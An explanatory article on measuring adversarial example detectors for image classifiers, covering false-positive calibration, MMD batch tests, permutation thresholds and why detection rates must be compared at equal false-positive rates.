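# Calibrating false-positive rates on clean data when comparing adversarial example detectors

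## Adversarial example detectors, thresholds and false positives

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine learning model get it wrong. An adversarial example detector is a program meant to catch such inputs before anyone relies on the model's answer. Most detectors compute a number for each input and raise an alarm when that number passes a threshold. The threshold determines both how many attacks the detector misses and how many ordinary inputs it wrongly flags. A detector that catches 95% of attacks may be excellent or useless, depending on how often it flags ordinary inputs.

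The best-known adversarial example started as a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked with GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and pictures from the ImageNet photo collection. They measured how the classifier's error J changes as each input value x changes, kept only the direction of that change (its sign), and multiplied it by a small constant ε:

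$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here θ is the classifier's parameters and y is the correct label. Adding η to the picture changes every value by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error. When ε is 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, people cannot see the difference. The review *Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows the clean panda, the perturbation, and the altered picture, which the classifier labels a gibbon, side by side.

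This recipe is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute its success to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. Each pixel changes only slightly, but the changes all push the network's output in the same direction, and their effects add up across many pixels.

A clean example, by contrast, is an ordinary input that nobody has altered to mislead the model.

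### Judging one input or a whole batch

A per-input detector scores each input separately and classifies it as adversarial or clean. Carlini and Wagner (2017) describe a simple one by Feinman and colleagues in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study that set out to break ten detectors. This detector runs the same image through the classifier about 30 times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. It flags the image as adversarial if this score is above a threshold. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.02 caught 96% of the adversarial examples from FGSM and another early attack, and flagged fewer than 1% of the clean digits. The detector caught 75% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's own, stronger attack.

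A batch test compares a batch of incoming inputs with a reference set of trusted clean examples and returns a single verdict on whether there is sufficient evidence that the batch as a whole differs in distribution from the clean data. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might run in practice. The system keeps a queue of recent queries and tests them whenever enough have accumulated. After an alarm, it can slow down the source, switch on more resource-intensive defences or send the traffic to a person. The batch may be an unknown mixture of clean and adversarial inputs, and the alarm alone does not identify which are adversarial.

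A batch test comes with an explicit limit on false alarms, which Zhou and colleagues find missing from the per-input detectors they cite. This seems to be due to how people have built and presented those detectors rather than an inherent limitation, since anyone with spare clean examples can calibrate a per-input detector too.

### The nominal level is a target

The vocabulary here comes from statistical hypothesis testing. The null hypothesis is that the inputs under test are clean and come from the same distribution as the reference set. The test statistic measures how far the query batch differs from the reference set. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) states that a test rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic exceeds a threshold $c_\alpha$, chosen so that this happens with probability at most α when the null hypothesis is true.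 The experimenter picks the nominal level α in advance, often 0.05.

Many papers report a p-value instead of comparing the statistic with a threshold. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed, and the test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most α. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the batch has a 3% chance of being clean. Nor does a p-value above 0.05 establish that the batch is clean, because the test may have had too few inputs to detect a difference. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) are using shorthand when they write, in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, that two samples with a p-value above the threshold "are from the same distribution".

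Two rates describe how a detector behaves in practice. The false-positive rate (FPR), also called the false-alarm rate or type I error, is the share of clean inputs or batches that it flags. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or test power, is the share of adversarial inputs or batches that it flags. Suppose a test set to α = 0.05 flags 62 of 1,000 clean batches and 840 of 1,000 adversarial ones. Its nominal level is 5%, its measured FPR is 6.2% and its detection rate is 84%. Raising the threshold cannot increase either the FPR or the detection rate.

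The actual false-positive rate (FPR) is often close to the nominal level, which is the rate the experimenter chose. Zhou and colleagues ran seven batch tests at a nominal 5% on batches of 50 clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures. The rejection rates ranged from 3.0% to 6.0%, and some of that spread is probably chance.

Gao and colleagues built two batch tests on features from well-known per-input detectors and found that both flagged clean batches much more than 5% of the time. They called these tests invalid and left them out of the rest of the comparison. This was the right decision because, as they point out, a method that rejects all incoming data would detect every attack.

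Even a perfectly calibrated batch test checks only whether two distributions are equal, not whether anyone has attacked the data, so a harmless shift can also trigger the alarm, as Zhou and colleagues note. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner, its unaltered images may no longer match the old reference set. The people who answer the alarm would call this a false positive, but the test was statistically correct to reject, because α limits the rejection rate only when the distributions are equal.

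The number of false alarms at a given FPR also depends on whether a detector tests single inputs or batches. On 10,000 clean inputs, a per-input detector with an FPR of 5% raises about 500 alarms. A batch test with the same FPR and batches of 50 runs on 200 batches and raises about ten alarms, each covering 50 inputs.

### Maximum mean discrepancy, with a calculation by hand

Most of this work relies on a test statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) set out in full in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. A smooth function that takes high values where reference examples are common and low values where query examples are common will have a higher average over the reference group than over the query group. The MMD is the largest difference in averages that any function in a suitably restricted class can produce. If the two distributions are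 identical, no function produces a difference, so the MMD is zero.

Nobody has to search through functions to compute it. The calculation needs only a kernel, which is a formula k(a, b) that scores how similar two inputs are. The squared MMD is then the average similarity within the first distribution, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity across the two. For n reference examples x and m query examples y, the unbiased estimator is

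$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i, x_j)}{n(n-1)} + \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i, y_j)}{m(m-1)} - 2 \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,\,j} k(x_i, y_j)}{nm}$$

"Unbiased" means the estimate is right on average over many samples. The first two sums leave out comparisons of a point with itself.

This example uses single numbers in place of images, with the Gaussian kernel $k(a, b) = e^{-(a-b)^2}$ as the measure of similarity. The similarity of two numbers is 1 at distance 0, 0.368 at distance 1, 0.018 at distance 2, and practically 0 beyond that. The reference set {0, 1, 2} has three pairs, at distances 1, 1 and 2, so the average similarity within it is (0.368 + 0.368 + 0.018) / 3 = 0.251.

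Now let the query batch be {3, 4}. Its only pair has similarity 0.368. Of the six pairs that join a reference number to a query number, only 2 and 3 are close neighbours, and the average over all six is 0.0675. The estimate is 0.251 + 0.368 − 2 × 0.0675 = 0.484. A query batch of {1, 2}, which lies inside the reference set, gives a very different result:

| | Query batch {3, 4} | Query batch {1, 2} |
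| --- | --- | --- |
| Average similarity within the reference set | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| Average similarity within the query batch | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Average similarity across the two | 0.0675 | 0.520 |
| Estimated squared MMD | 0.484 | −0.421 |

An estimate of a squared distance can be negative without being a mistake. When the distributions are the same, the true value is zero, so an estimator that is right on average must sometimes give values below zero.

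Papers do not all use this formula. Gretton and colleagues also give a biased version, which keeps the self-comparisons and tends to be too high. They give a simpler unbiased version for groups of equal size, which Gao and colleagues use. The values differ slightly, so a threshold computed for one version should not be used with another.

Whether 0.484 is large enough to reject the null hypothesis depends on how large the statistic tends to get when that hypothesis is true. This varies with the kernel, the data and the sizes of the two groups, and there is rarely a usable formula for it, so most batch tests estimate it from the data. They either shuffle the reference and query labels at random (permutation calibration) or multiply the terms of the statistic by random weights (the wild bootstrap).

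### How batch testing rose, fell and came back

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) applied this kind of test, an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel, to adversarial examples for handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. Clean batches passed about 95% of the time, as expected at a significance level of 0.05. For most attacks, 50 adversarial examples were enough for the test to reject in all 200 runs. One attack on a digit classifier required 100 examples, and an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per digit went undetected even with 500. The test could not identify individual adversarial inputs, so Grosse and colleagues added a per-input detector by training the model to assign adversarial examples to an extra "outlier" class.

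A few months later, Carlini and Wagner repeated the MMD test with a stronger attack, which searches for the nearest input the classifier gets wrong. The test found no difference between clean and adversarial images with 100 digits, or on CIFAR-10 even with all 10,000 test images. They concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples "without significant modification".

Both 2017 results have been superseded because they concern a Gaussian kernel applied to the inputs themselves. Gao and colleagues reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 and traced it to that kernel, to neglect of its settings, and to a false assumption that adversarial examples are independent of one another. Their replacement, SAMMD (semantic-aware MMD), computes the MMD mainly on features from one of a classifier's last layers, where clean and adversarial images differ considerably. With batches of 500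 images, it had the highest detection rate of the tests they compared.

Five hundred is a lot of images to collect before raising an alarm. Zhou and colleagues found that an MMD test on such features detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. Their diagnosis is that MMD mostly registers a shift in the average position of the features, while adversarial examples also change how the features spread. They propose three statistics:

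- Variance discrepancy (VD) is the squared difference between the spread of the reference set's features and the spread of the query batch's features.
- Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) adds small random noise to each input many times, records how the features vary in response, and compares those patterns of variation between the two groups.
- USAD (uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection) combines VD and PCD into one statistic, with weights that allow for the overlap between them.

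With ten images per batch and PGD, an attack that repeats small FGSM-like steps, SAMMD detected 29% of adversarial batches and USAD detected essentially all of them. When the attacker knew the statistic and tried to keep it low, the detection rate of VD alone dropped from 100% to 19%, while USAD still detected 82%.

It is less clear whether this answers Carlini and Wagner. Zhou and colleagues also test USAD against the 2017 attack, and USAD catches it reliably once each pixel may change by 3/255 or more. But they limit their iterative attacks to five steps within a fixed budget, which makes the attacks weaker than a long search for the nearest adversarial example. The evidence that batch tests can work is much stronger than it was in 2017, but it does not yet fully show that they withstand the attack that first discredited them.

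### Three jobs for clean data

Clean examples serve three purposes in these experiments, and it is easy to let one set of images do all of them.

Clean data has three uses. The first is training or tuning, such as fitting the detector, choosing the kernel's settings, or estimating the weights that USAD uses. The second is calibration, which means setting the threshold. A per-input detector needs a calibration set, which is a group of clean examples used only to set one fixed threshold. A batch test with permutation calibration computes a new threshold for each batch from the reference set and the query batch themselves. The third use is checking, which requires a check set of clean examples used only to measure the FPR once the threshold is fixed. To check their tests, Zhou and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 test images in half, drew reference sets from one half and query batches from the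 other, and counted how often the tests flagged a clean batch.

Suppose someone sets a threshold so that exactly 50 of 1,000 clean scores lie above it. The FPR measured on those same 1,000 examples will be 5.0% for any detector, even one that flags 20% of new clean inputs. Tuning a detector on the test data can bias the result in a similar way. For instance, the proof that USAD keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α requires that its weights come from clean data independent of the samples under test.

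## Why detection rates can be compared only at the same false-positive rate

A detector that flags every input has a 100% detection rate but is useless, because it also flags every clean example. Flagging 30% of inputs at random is no better, because it catches 30% of attacks at an FPR of 30%. Random flagging can reach any detection rate at an equal FPR, so a detection rate reported without its FPR is close to meaningless.

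Lowering a real detector's threshold usually raises its detection rate, but it also raises the FPR. The detector gets no better at telling clean inputs from adversarial ones. Detection rates measured at different FPRs therefore depend both on how well the detectors separate the two kinds of input and on where their thresholds were set.

### A worked example with two detectors

Suppose two per-input detectors, A and B, produce scores that follow normal distributions with a variance of 1. Clean examples average 0 under both. Adversarial examples average 2 under A and 1.7 under B, so A separates the two groups better.

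Let $z_\alpha$ be the threshold that a share α of clean scores exceeds, and let d be the distance between the clean and adversarial averages. The detection rate at an FPR of α is then

$$D(\alpha) = \Phi(d - z_\alpha)$$

where Φ(u) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below u.

B's designers choose a threshold of 1.175, which 12% of clean scores exceed. B catches Φ(0.525), or about 70% of attacks. A's designers choose 1.645, which 5% of clean scores exceed, and A catches Φ(0.355), or about 64%. Anyone who compares 70% with 64% will pick the worse detector. At a common FPR the order reverses:

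| FPR | Detection rate of A | Detection rate of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 80% | 70% |
| 5% | 64% | 52% |
| 1% | 37% | 27% |

B loses about 18 points between 12% and 5% FPR purely because of the threshold, which is three times its apparent lead over A.

The detectors' achieved FPRs, which are themselves uncertain, have to match, and aiming for 5% with both doesn't guarantee that. If B's threshold was meant to give 5% but actually flags 8% of clean examples, B catches 62% of adversarial examples and comes close to A's detection rate. *PASA* (2024) introduces a detector based on how a model's prediction and its explanation respond to noise. It sets thresholds for FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10% on validation data, warns that the test data are unlikely to give the same rates, and plots the achieved FPR against the intended one.

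### Two baselines that failed on clean data

Gao and colleagues ran this check before comparing detection rates, and it ruled out the two batch tests they had built on features from per-input detectors. One applied the MMD to local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which uses the distances from an input to its neighbours to estimate how many directions the data spread in around it. The other used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those typical of a class, relative to how much those features normally vary.

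Both tests rejected clean CIFAR-10 batches far more often than the nominal 5%. If they had stayed in the comparison, high detection rates would have been hard to interpret, because a test that often flags clean batches will flag many adversarial batches for the same reason.

The paper attributes the high rejection rate on clean data to the sensitivity of LID and Mahalanobis features to any perturbation, which makes the tests mistake clean data for adversarial data. This explanation seems incomplete. Two groups of clean images from one distribution differ only by chance, and a correctly set threshold allows for chance differences however sensitive the features are. A rejection rate far above 5% suggests that some step treated the reference set and the query batch differently, or that the threshold was too low.

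The remaining tests did not all have the same FPR. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, SAMMD (the test the paper proposes) flagged 5.3% of clean batches, while the older MMD test with a Gaussian kernel flagged only 1.5%. Under the normal model above, a test that catches 50% of attacks at an FPR of 1.5% would catch about 71% at 5.3%, so some of SAMMD's lead on SVHN may come from a looser effective threshold. The comparison on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, is fairer because SAMMD flagged 4.9% of clean batches and all but one of the other tests flagged between 3.9% and 5.2%. SAMMD had the highest detection rate there too.

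### Near-perfect detection with a high false-positive rate

Other papers report the FPR, but the detection rate gets most of the attention. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports detection rates of at least 98.8% on ImageNet, with FPRs between 9% and 55%.

Their method shows why the two rates are linked. A classifier's margin on an image is the gap between its highest class score and the next highest. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the scores can change as the image changes. If an attacker may move an image x by a distance of at most ε, the margin q of a successful adversarial example x̂ satisfies

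$$q(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon - q(x)$$

The clean margin q(x) is never negative, so every successful attack within the budget ε has a margin of at most √2Lε. A detector that flags every image with a margin up to that value catches all of these attacks, but it also flags every clean image with a margin that small. It flags more clean images as ε grows.

Nobody knows a useful value of L for ordinary networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it near each input. Their detector $D_{Adv}$ does this with one deliberately perturbed copy of the input, and $D_{lc}$ also uses a nearby point where the margin is large. They tested both on 500 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, against an attack that takes repeated small steps. The comparison detector uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and picks the most common label.

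| Detector (detection rate / FPR) | Budget ε = 0.1 | Budget ε = 0.6 | Budget ε = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $D_{Adv}$ | 99.5% / 9.0% | 99.4% / 37.8% | 99.8% / 54.8% |
| $D_{lc}$ | 99.7% / 9.4% | 98.8% / 37.2% | 99.8% / 53.5% |
| Smoothing | 34.0% / 17.0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The two headline figures, the lowest detection rate and the highest FPR, come from different settings. $D_{lc}$ has the lowest detection rate, 98.8%, at ε = 0.6, where its FPR is 37.2%. $D_{Adv}$ has the highest FPR, 54.8%, at ε = 1.0, where its detection rate is 99.8%. At the two larger budgets, the smoothing detector has the highest detection rate in the table because it flags every input.

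A pair such as 99.8% detection and 54.8% FPR shows that the detector beats random flagging, which would catch 54.8% of attacks at that FPR. It doesn't show how the detector would do at 5% FPR. Ignoring about ten in eleven alarms at random would lower the FPR to 5%, but it would also lower the detection rate to 9%. Raising the threshold should do better than that, but from this pair alone, the detection rate at 5% FPR could be anywhere from 9% to 99.8%. The pair at ε = 0.1 is much more informative, because the same argument guarantees at least 55% detection at 5% FPR.

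Detectors can be compared at unequal FPRs when one has both the higher detection rate and the lower FPR. On ViT-B/16, another image classifier, with ε = 0.1, $D_{lc}$ caught 100% of attacks at 3.6% FPR, while another detector, A²D, caught 89.5% at 11.2%. $D_{lc}$ would therefore also have the higher detection rate at any common FPR between those two values. At ε = 0.5, however, $D_{lc}$ caught 99.0% at 15.4% FPR and A²D caught 90.3% at 11.2%, and these results don't show which is better at 11.2%.

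Zhang and colleagues argue that missing an attack does more harm than refusing a clean input in systems that send refused inputs to a fallback such as human review. That can justify a high FPR, though 54.8% means refusing more than half of all clean images. Even in such systems, detectors shouldn't be ranked by detection rate alone. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, $D_{lc}$ caught every attack with an FPR of 93.6%, but most operators would want the rival ContraNet, which caught 85.0% with an FPR of 9.0%.

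### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even 5% can be a high FPR. If 1% of 1,000 queries are adversarial, a detector with a 5% FPR raises about 50 false alarms on the 990 clean queries. Even if it detected all 10 attacks, it would raise about five false alarms for every attack it caught.

If π is the share of queries that are adversarial, the share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

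At π = 1%, the detection rate must be 99 times the FPR before half the alarms are real. For detectors A and B the expected results are:

| Detector and FPR | Attacks caught out of 10 | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B at 12% | 7.0 | 119 | 6% |
| A at 5% | 6.4 | 50 | 11% |
| A at 1% | 3.7 | 10 | 27% |
| A at 0.1% | 1.4 | 1 | 58% |

B's detection rate is six percentage points higher than A's, but per 1,000 queries B catches less than one extra attack and raises about 70 more false alarms. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, as is common in experiments, A at 5% FPR would have a precision of 93%, which would hide the false-alarm problem.

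Batch tests need a different calculation. If the same 1,000 queries are split into 20 batches of 50, the ten attacks could all land in one batch and make up 20% of it, or land in ten different batches and make up 2% of each. Zhou and colleagues tested mixed batches with as little as 20% adversarial content. A detection rate measured on entirely adversarial batches would greatly overstate how often the test detects a batch with one attack.

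### What the alternatives hide

Comparing detectors at a fixed FPR requires choosing that rate, and researchers have often preferred measures that seem to avoid the choice. Most of these come from the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold. Flagging inputs at random gives a diagonal line, and a better detector's curve bends towards the top left corner.

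The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) adopted it because accuracy depends on the threshold, and the right threshold depends on how a practitioner weighs misses against false alarms. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. Detector A has a higher AUROC (0.921) than detector B (0.885) whatever thresholds their designers chose.

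AUROC averages the detection rate over all FPRs, including ones that no operator would accept. The part of the curve below 1% FPR contributes at most 0.01 to the area, so a detector that caught nothing below 1% FPR and everything above it would score 0.99.

A third detector, C, has clean scores like A's, but its adversarial scores average 3.16 with a standard deviation of 2, so some attacks are easy to distinguish from clean inputs and others are not.

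| Measure | A | C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Detection rate at 5% FPR | 64% | 78% |
| Detection rate at 1% FPR | 37% | 66% |
| Best accuracy, equal class sizes | 84% | 87% |
| FPR at 95% detection | 36% | 55% |

The two curves cross at an FPR of about 20%. C is better below that and A is better above it, and AUROC cannot distinguish them.

Researchers have argued this point most fully for membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) objects to average-case measures in security and recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a low FPR. In *ImpMIA* (2025), two attacks on CIFAR-10 both had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.81, but one identified far more training records at very low FPRs. The argument also applies to adversarial example detectors because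 it depends only on the harm false positives cause.

To show performance at low FPRs, *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends drawing the ROC curve on a logarithmic scale, and *LeakBoost* (2026) reports the area under only the low-FPR part of the curve, with the full area as a supplement. The full AUROC is reasonable in early research, when researchers want to know whether a score contains any signal and don't yet know the FPR at which they would use it. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) compares three detectors both at a common 5% FPR and by AUROC, and marks in red the attacks for which detection falls below 50%.

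The area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate, takes base rates into account, but it uses the base rate of the test set. If half the test inputs are adversarial, the area has little bearing on a system where 1% of inputs are.

Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful or useless. On equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, such a detector could catch 20% of attacks with no false alarms, or catch all of them while also flagging 80% of clean inputs.

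*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a detector with fairly high accuracy but many false alarms. The detector compares a model's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy. With the threshold that gave the best accuracy on training data, it reached 87.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, from a detection rate of 95.3% and an FPR of 20.3%. If only 1% of inputs were adversarial, its accuracy would be about 80%, lower than the 99% accuracy of a detector that never raised an alarm.

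The most accurate threshold also depends on the share of adversarial inputs. For detector A, it gives an FPR of 16% when the classes are equal in size. When only 1% of inputs are adversarial, the most accurate threshold is a different one, which gives an FPR of 0.05% and catches only about 10% of attacks. Accuracy is a sensible measure when the test set has the same mix as real traffic and the two kinds of error are equally harmful, which is rare in security.

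**FPR at 95% detection.** This measure also matches detectors on one rate, but it fixes the detection rate and compares the FPRs. *MEAD* (2022) uses it alongside AUROC, and *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) uses a version at 90%. It suits systems in which a missed attack does serious harm and a false alarm does little.

However, AUROC often reflects a part of the curve where nobody would run the detector. In *MEAD*, a detector with an AUROC of 88.0% on one group of attacks had a false-positive rate of 58.1% at 95% detection. Detector A also has a higher AUROC than C, although C catches nearly twice as many attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

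The best argument for fixing the FPR is probably a practical one. A defender can set a threshold for 5% FPR using only clean examples, which they already have. Setting a threshold for 95% detection requires examples of the attack, and that threshold is wrong as soon as the attacker changes the attack.

Some teams choose the threshold that maximises true alarms minus false alarms. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes how this went wrong in a competition to recognise deepfakes (synthetic or manipulated images of faces). The task differs from detecting adversarial examples, but the threshold problem is the same.

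Their system called an image fake if either of two detectors gave it a probability above 0.5. They added a rule that also called an image fake if both probabilities exceeded a lower cut-off, which they tuned on 5,000 fake and 2,000 real images. The last two columns below show their counts as rates.

| Cut-off | Extra fakes caught | Extra real images flagged | Net gain | Share of all fakes | Share of all real images |
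| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 825 | 392 | 433 | 16.5% | 19.6% |
| 0.06 | 578 | 173 | 405 | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.10 | 356 | 94 | 262 | 7.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.30 | 74 | 13 | 61 | 1.5% | 0.7% |

Kim and colleagues chose 0.04 because it had the largest net gain. But it raised the FPR by more than the detection rate, and produced a net gain only because fakes outnumbered real images by 2.5 to 1. If they had used the difference between the detection rate and the FPR, they would have chosen 0.06. In the competition, the system correctly classified only 43% of the images in one set of real images and 57% in the other. They attribute this to the tuning, but the new rule raised the FPR by only about 20 points on their own data, so the tuning probably doesn't fully explain the result.

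Net gain can be a good criterion for someone who knows what proportion of inputs are attacks and how harmful each kind of error is, and who weights the counts accordingly. But an attacker can change that proportion at will, so a threshold tuned this way may not stay optimal for long.

### Which false-positive rate to use

Papers use no single standard false-positive rate (FPR). *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) compares its detectors at 10%, but says the level should depend on how critical safety is and expects stricter levels to become standard. Batch tests usually use 5%. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the detection rate at 1% FPR, and preferably a ROC curve. They found that two detectors trained on adversarial examples needed an FPR of 40% to catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10, and they considered that FPR alone enough to call the detectors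 a failure.

The FPR used for comparison should depend on how many clean inputs the system receives and how much harm a false alarm does. A service with a million clean queries a day would get 50,000 false alarms at an FPR of 5% and 1,000 at 0.1%. Because ROC curves can cross, it is worth reporting detection rates at two or three FPRs, chosen before anyone looks at the attack results. Measuring a very low FPR takes a lot of clean data. At 0.1%, a set of 1,000 clean examples produces one false alarm on average, which is too few to tell whether two detectors have the same FPR.

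## Setting a batch test's threshold by permutation

Permutation calibration works because, if the query batch is clean, the labels "reference" and "query" are interchangeable. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the statistic therefore gives values that were as likely to occur as the observed one. An observed value larger than nearly all of these is evidence against the null hypothesis that the batch is clean.

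The statistician R. A. Fisher described the idea in 1935 and assumed that the tester would go through every possible shuffle. Real samples have far too many shuffles for that, so almost everyone now uses a random selection of them, a method Meyer Dwass first studied in 1957.

### The algorithm

Take a reference set of n clean examples, a query batch of m inputs and a nominal level α.

1. Fix the statistic and the number of shuffles, R, before looking at the data.
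2. Compute the observed statistic, T₀.
3. Pool all n + m items and put them in random order. Treat the first n as the reference set and the other m as the query batch, and recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are R shuffled statistics, T₁ to T_R.
5. Count b, the number of shuffled statistics at least as large as T₀, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{R + 1}$$

6. Raise an alarm if p ≤ α.

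Comparing T₀ to a threshold gives the same verdicts. With R = 100 and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 96th smallest of the 100 shuffled statistics, and the test raises an alarm when T₀ exceeds it.

For very small samples it is possible to try every split. The earlier hand calculation compared the reference set {0, 1, 2} with the query batch {3, 4} and got an estimated squared MMD of 0.484. There are ten ways to choose two of these five numbers as the query batch:

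| Numbers labelled "query" | Estimated squared MMD |
| --- | --- |
| {3, 4} (observed) and {0, 1} | 0.484 |
| {1, 2} and {2, 3} | 0.227 |
| {0, 4} | −0.006 |
| {0, 2} and {2, 4} | −0.227 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 4} | −0.251 |
| {1, 3} | −0.460 |

Two of the ten splits reach 0.484, so the p-value is 0.20 and there is no alarm. (The observed split is already among the ten, so the exact p-value is simply 2/10.)

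When groups are very small, a permutation test may be unable to raise an alarm however well separated they are. The groups {1, 2, 3} and {7, 8, 9} don't overlap, and their averages differ by 6. Six items can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. If the statistic is the absolute difference between the group averages, only the observed split and the same split with the groups swapped reach 6. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so a test at α = 0.05 can never raise an alarm with three items per group. With four items per group, there are 70 splits, and the smallest p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029.

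The MMD has the same mirror-image problem when the groups are equal in size, because swapping them doesn't change its value. None of this matters for realistic batches, because 100 images can be split into two groups of 50 in about 10²⁹ ways.

### Why the false-positive rate is at most α

Items are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Under the null hypothesis, the reference examples and the queries are independent draws from one distribution, so the pooled items are exchangeable. The proof shows that the R + 1 statistics are then exchangeable too, and finishes with a counting argument.

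Under the null hypothesis, shuffling the pool before the test would not change any probabilities, so we can treat the observed arrangement as a random shuffle. Each further shuffle gives another uniformly random arrangement, independent of the previous one. For any given set of n + m items, all R + 1 arrangements are therefore independent draws from the same collection of arrangements, and T₀ is no more likely to be large than any of the other statistics.

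Now let k be α(R + 1), rounded down. The alarm goes off exactly when at most k of the R + 1 statistics, counting T₀ itself, are at least as large as T₀. In any list of numbers, at most k entries can have that property: take the smallest entry that has it, and every other entry that has it must be among the k numbers at least as large. Since each of the R + 1 entries is equally likely to be the observed one,

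$$\Pr(p \le \alpha) \le \frac{\lfloor \alpha (R+1) \rfloor}{R+1} \le \alpha$$

The proof requires exchangeable items, and successive frames of a video, for example, are not exchangeable. It makes no assumption about the sample size, the kernel or the shape of the data. It also covers approximate statistics, and *Compress Then Test* (2023) uses permutation thresholds for several fast approximations of the MMD.

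Hemerik and Goeman (2014) gave essentially this argument in *Exact testing with random permutations* to close a gap in earlier work. People had justified random shuffles by treating the shuffled statistics as independent simulations from the null distribution, but the statistics are not independent because they all reuse the same items. The argument works because the set of all shuffles is a group, so combining two shuffles or undoing one always gives another shuffle in the set. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) extends the result to any exchangeable collection of random shuffles.

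Hemerik and Goeman warn against "balanced" shuffles, which put equal numbers of the original reference and query items into each new group. Any chance difference between the original groups then cancels out in every shuffle, so the shuffled statistics are too small and the test raises too many false alarms.

The observed data must also go through the same processing as the shuffled data. *DOMIC* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in how two variables depend on each other, gives an example with ranked data. Breaking ties at random is harmless, but ranking tied values by time order invalidates the test, because the observed ranks then always rise with time within a tie and the shuffled ones usually don't. Something similar could happen with image features, because some networks normalise each image using the other images in its batch. If the reference set and the query batch go through such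 a network separately, their features depend partly on which group they came from, and even a clean batch can look different from the reference set.

### What the 5% averages over

The 5% false-positive rate is guaranteed only on average over new reference sets, new clean query batches and new random shuffles. If an operator uses one reference set for a year, the rate for that set may differ from 5%.

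The false-positive rate averages 5% over all reference sets, but it can be very different for any one of them. Suppose the statistic is the difference between two group averages, the data are roughly normal and both groups are the same size. If the reference set's average equals the true average, only about 0.6% of clean batches trigger an alarm. If it is two standard errors off, about 22% do. With a reference set ten times the size of the query batch, these rates become about 4% and 8%, so a reference set that will be reused should be much larger than the batches.

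### The "+1" in the p-value

A test usually has too high an FPR if its p-value is computed as b/R, the share of shuffled statistics at least as large as the observed one. Many people use b/R, and this problem arises even though it is an unbiased estimate of the p-value from all possible shuffles.

Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain why in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. Without ties, T₀ is equally likely to take any rank among the R + 1 statistics, so b takes each value from 0 to R with probability 1/(R + 1). With R = 100, rejecting when b/100 ≤ 0.05 means rejecting for b = 0 to 5, which gives a true level of 6/101, or 5.94%. With the corrected formula, the test rejects only for b = 0 to 4, which gives a true level of 5/101, or 4.95%.

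| Shuffles R | Nominal level | True level with "+1" | True level without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 99 | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 5% | 4.95% | 5.94% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.99% |

At R = 99, the two formulas lead to the same decisions at the 5% level. With α = 0.05 and no ties, the true level is exactly 5% when α(R + 1) is a whole number, as it is for R = 99, 999 or 1,999.

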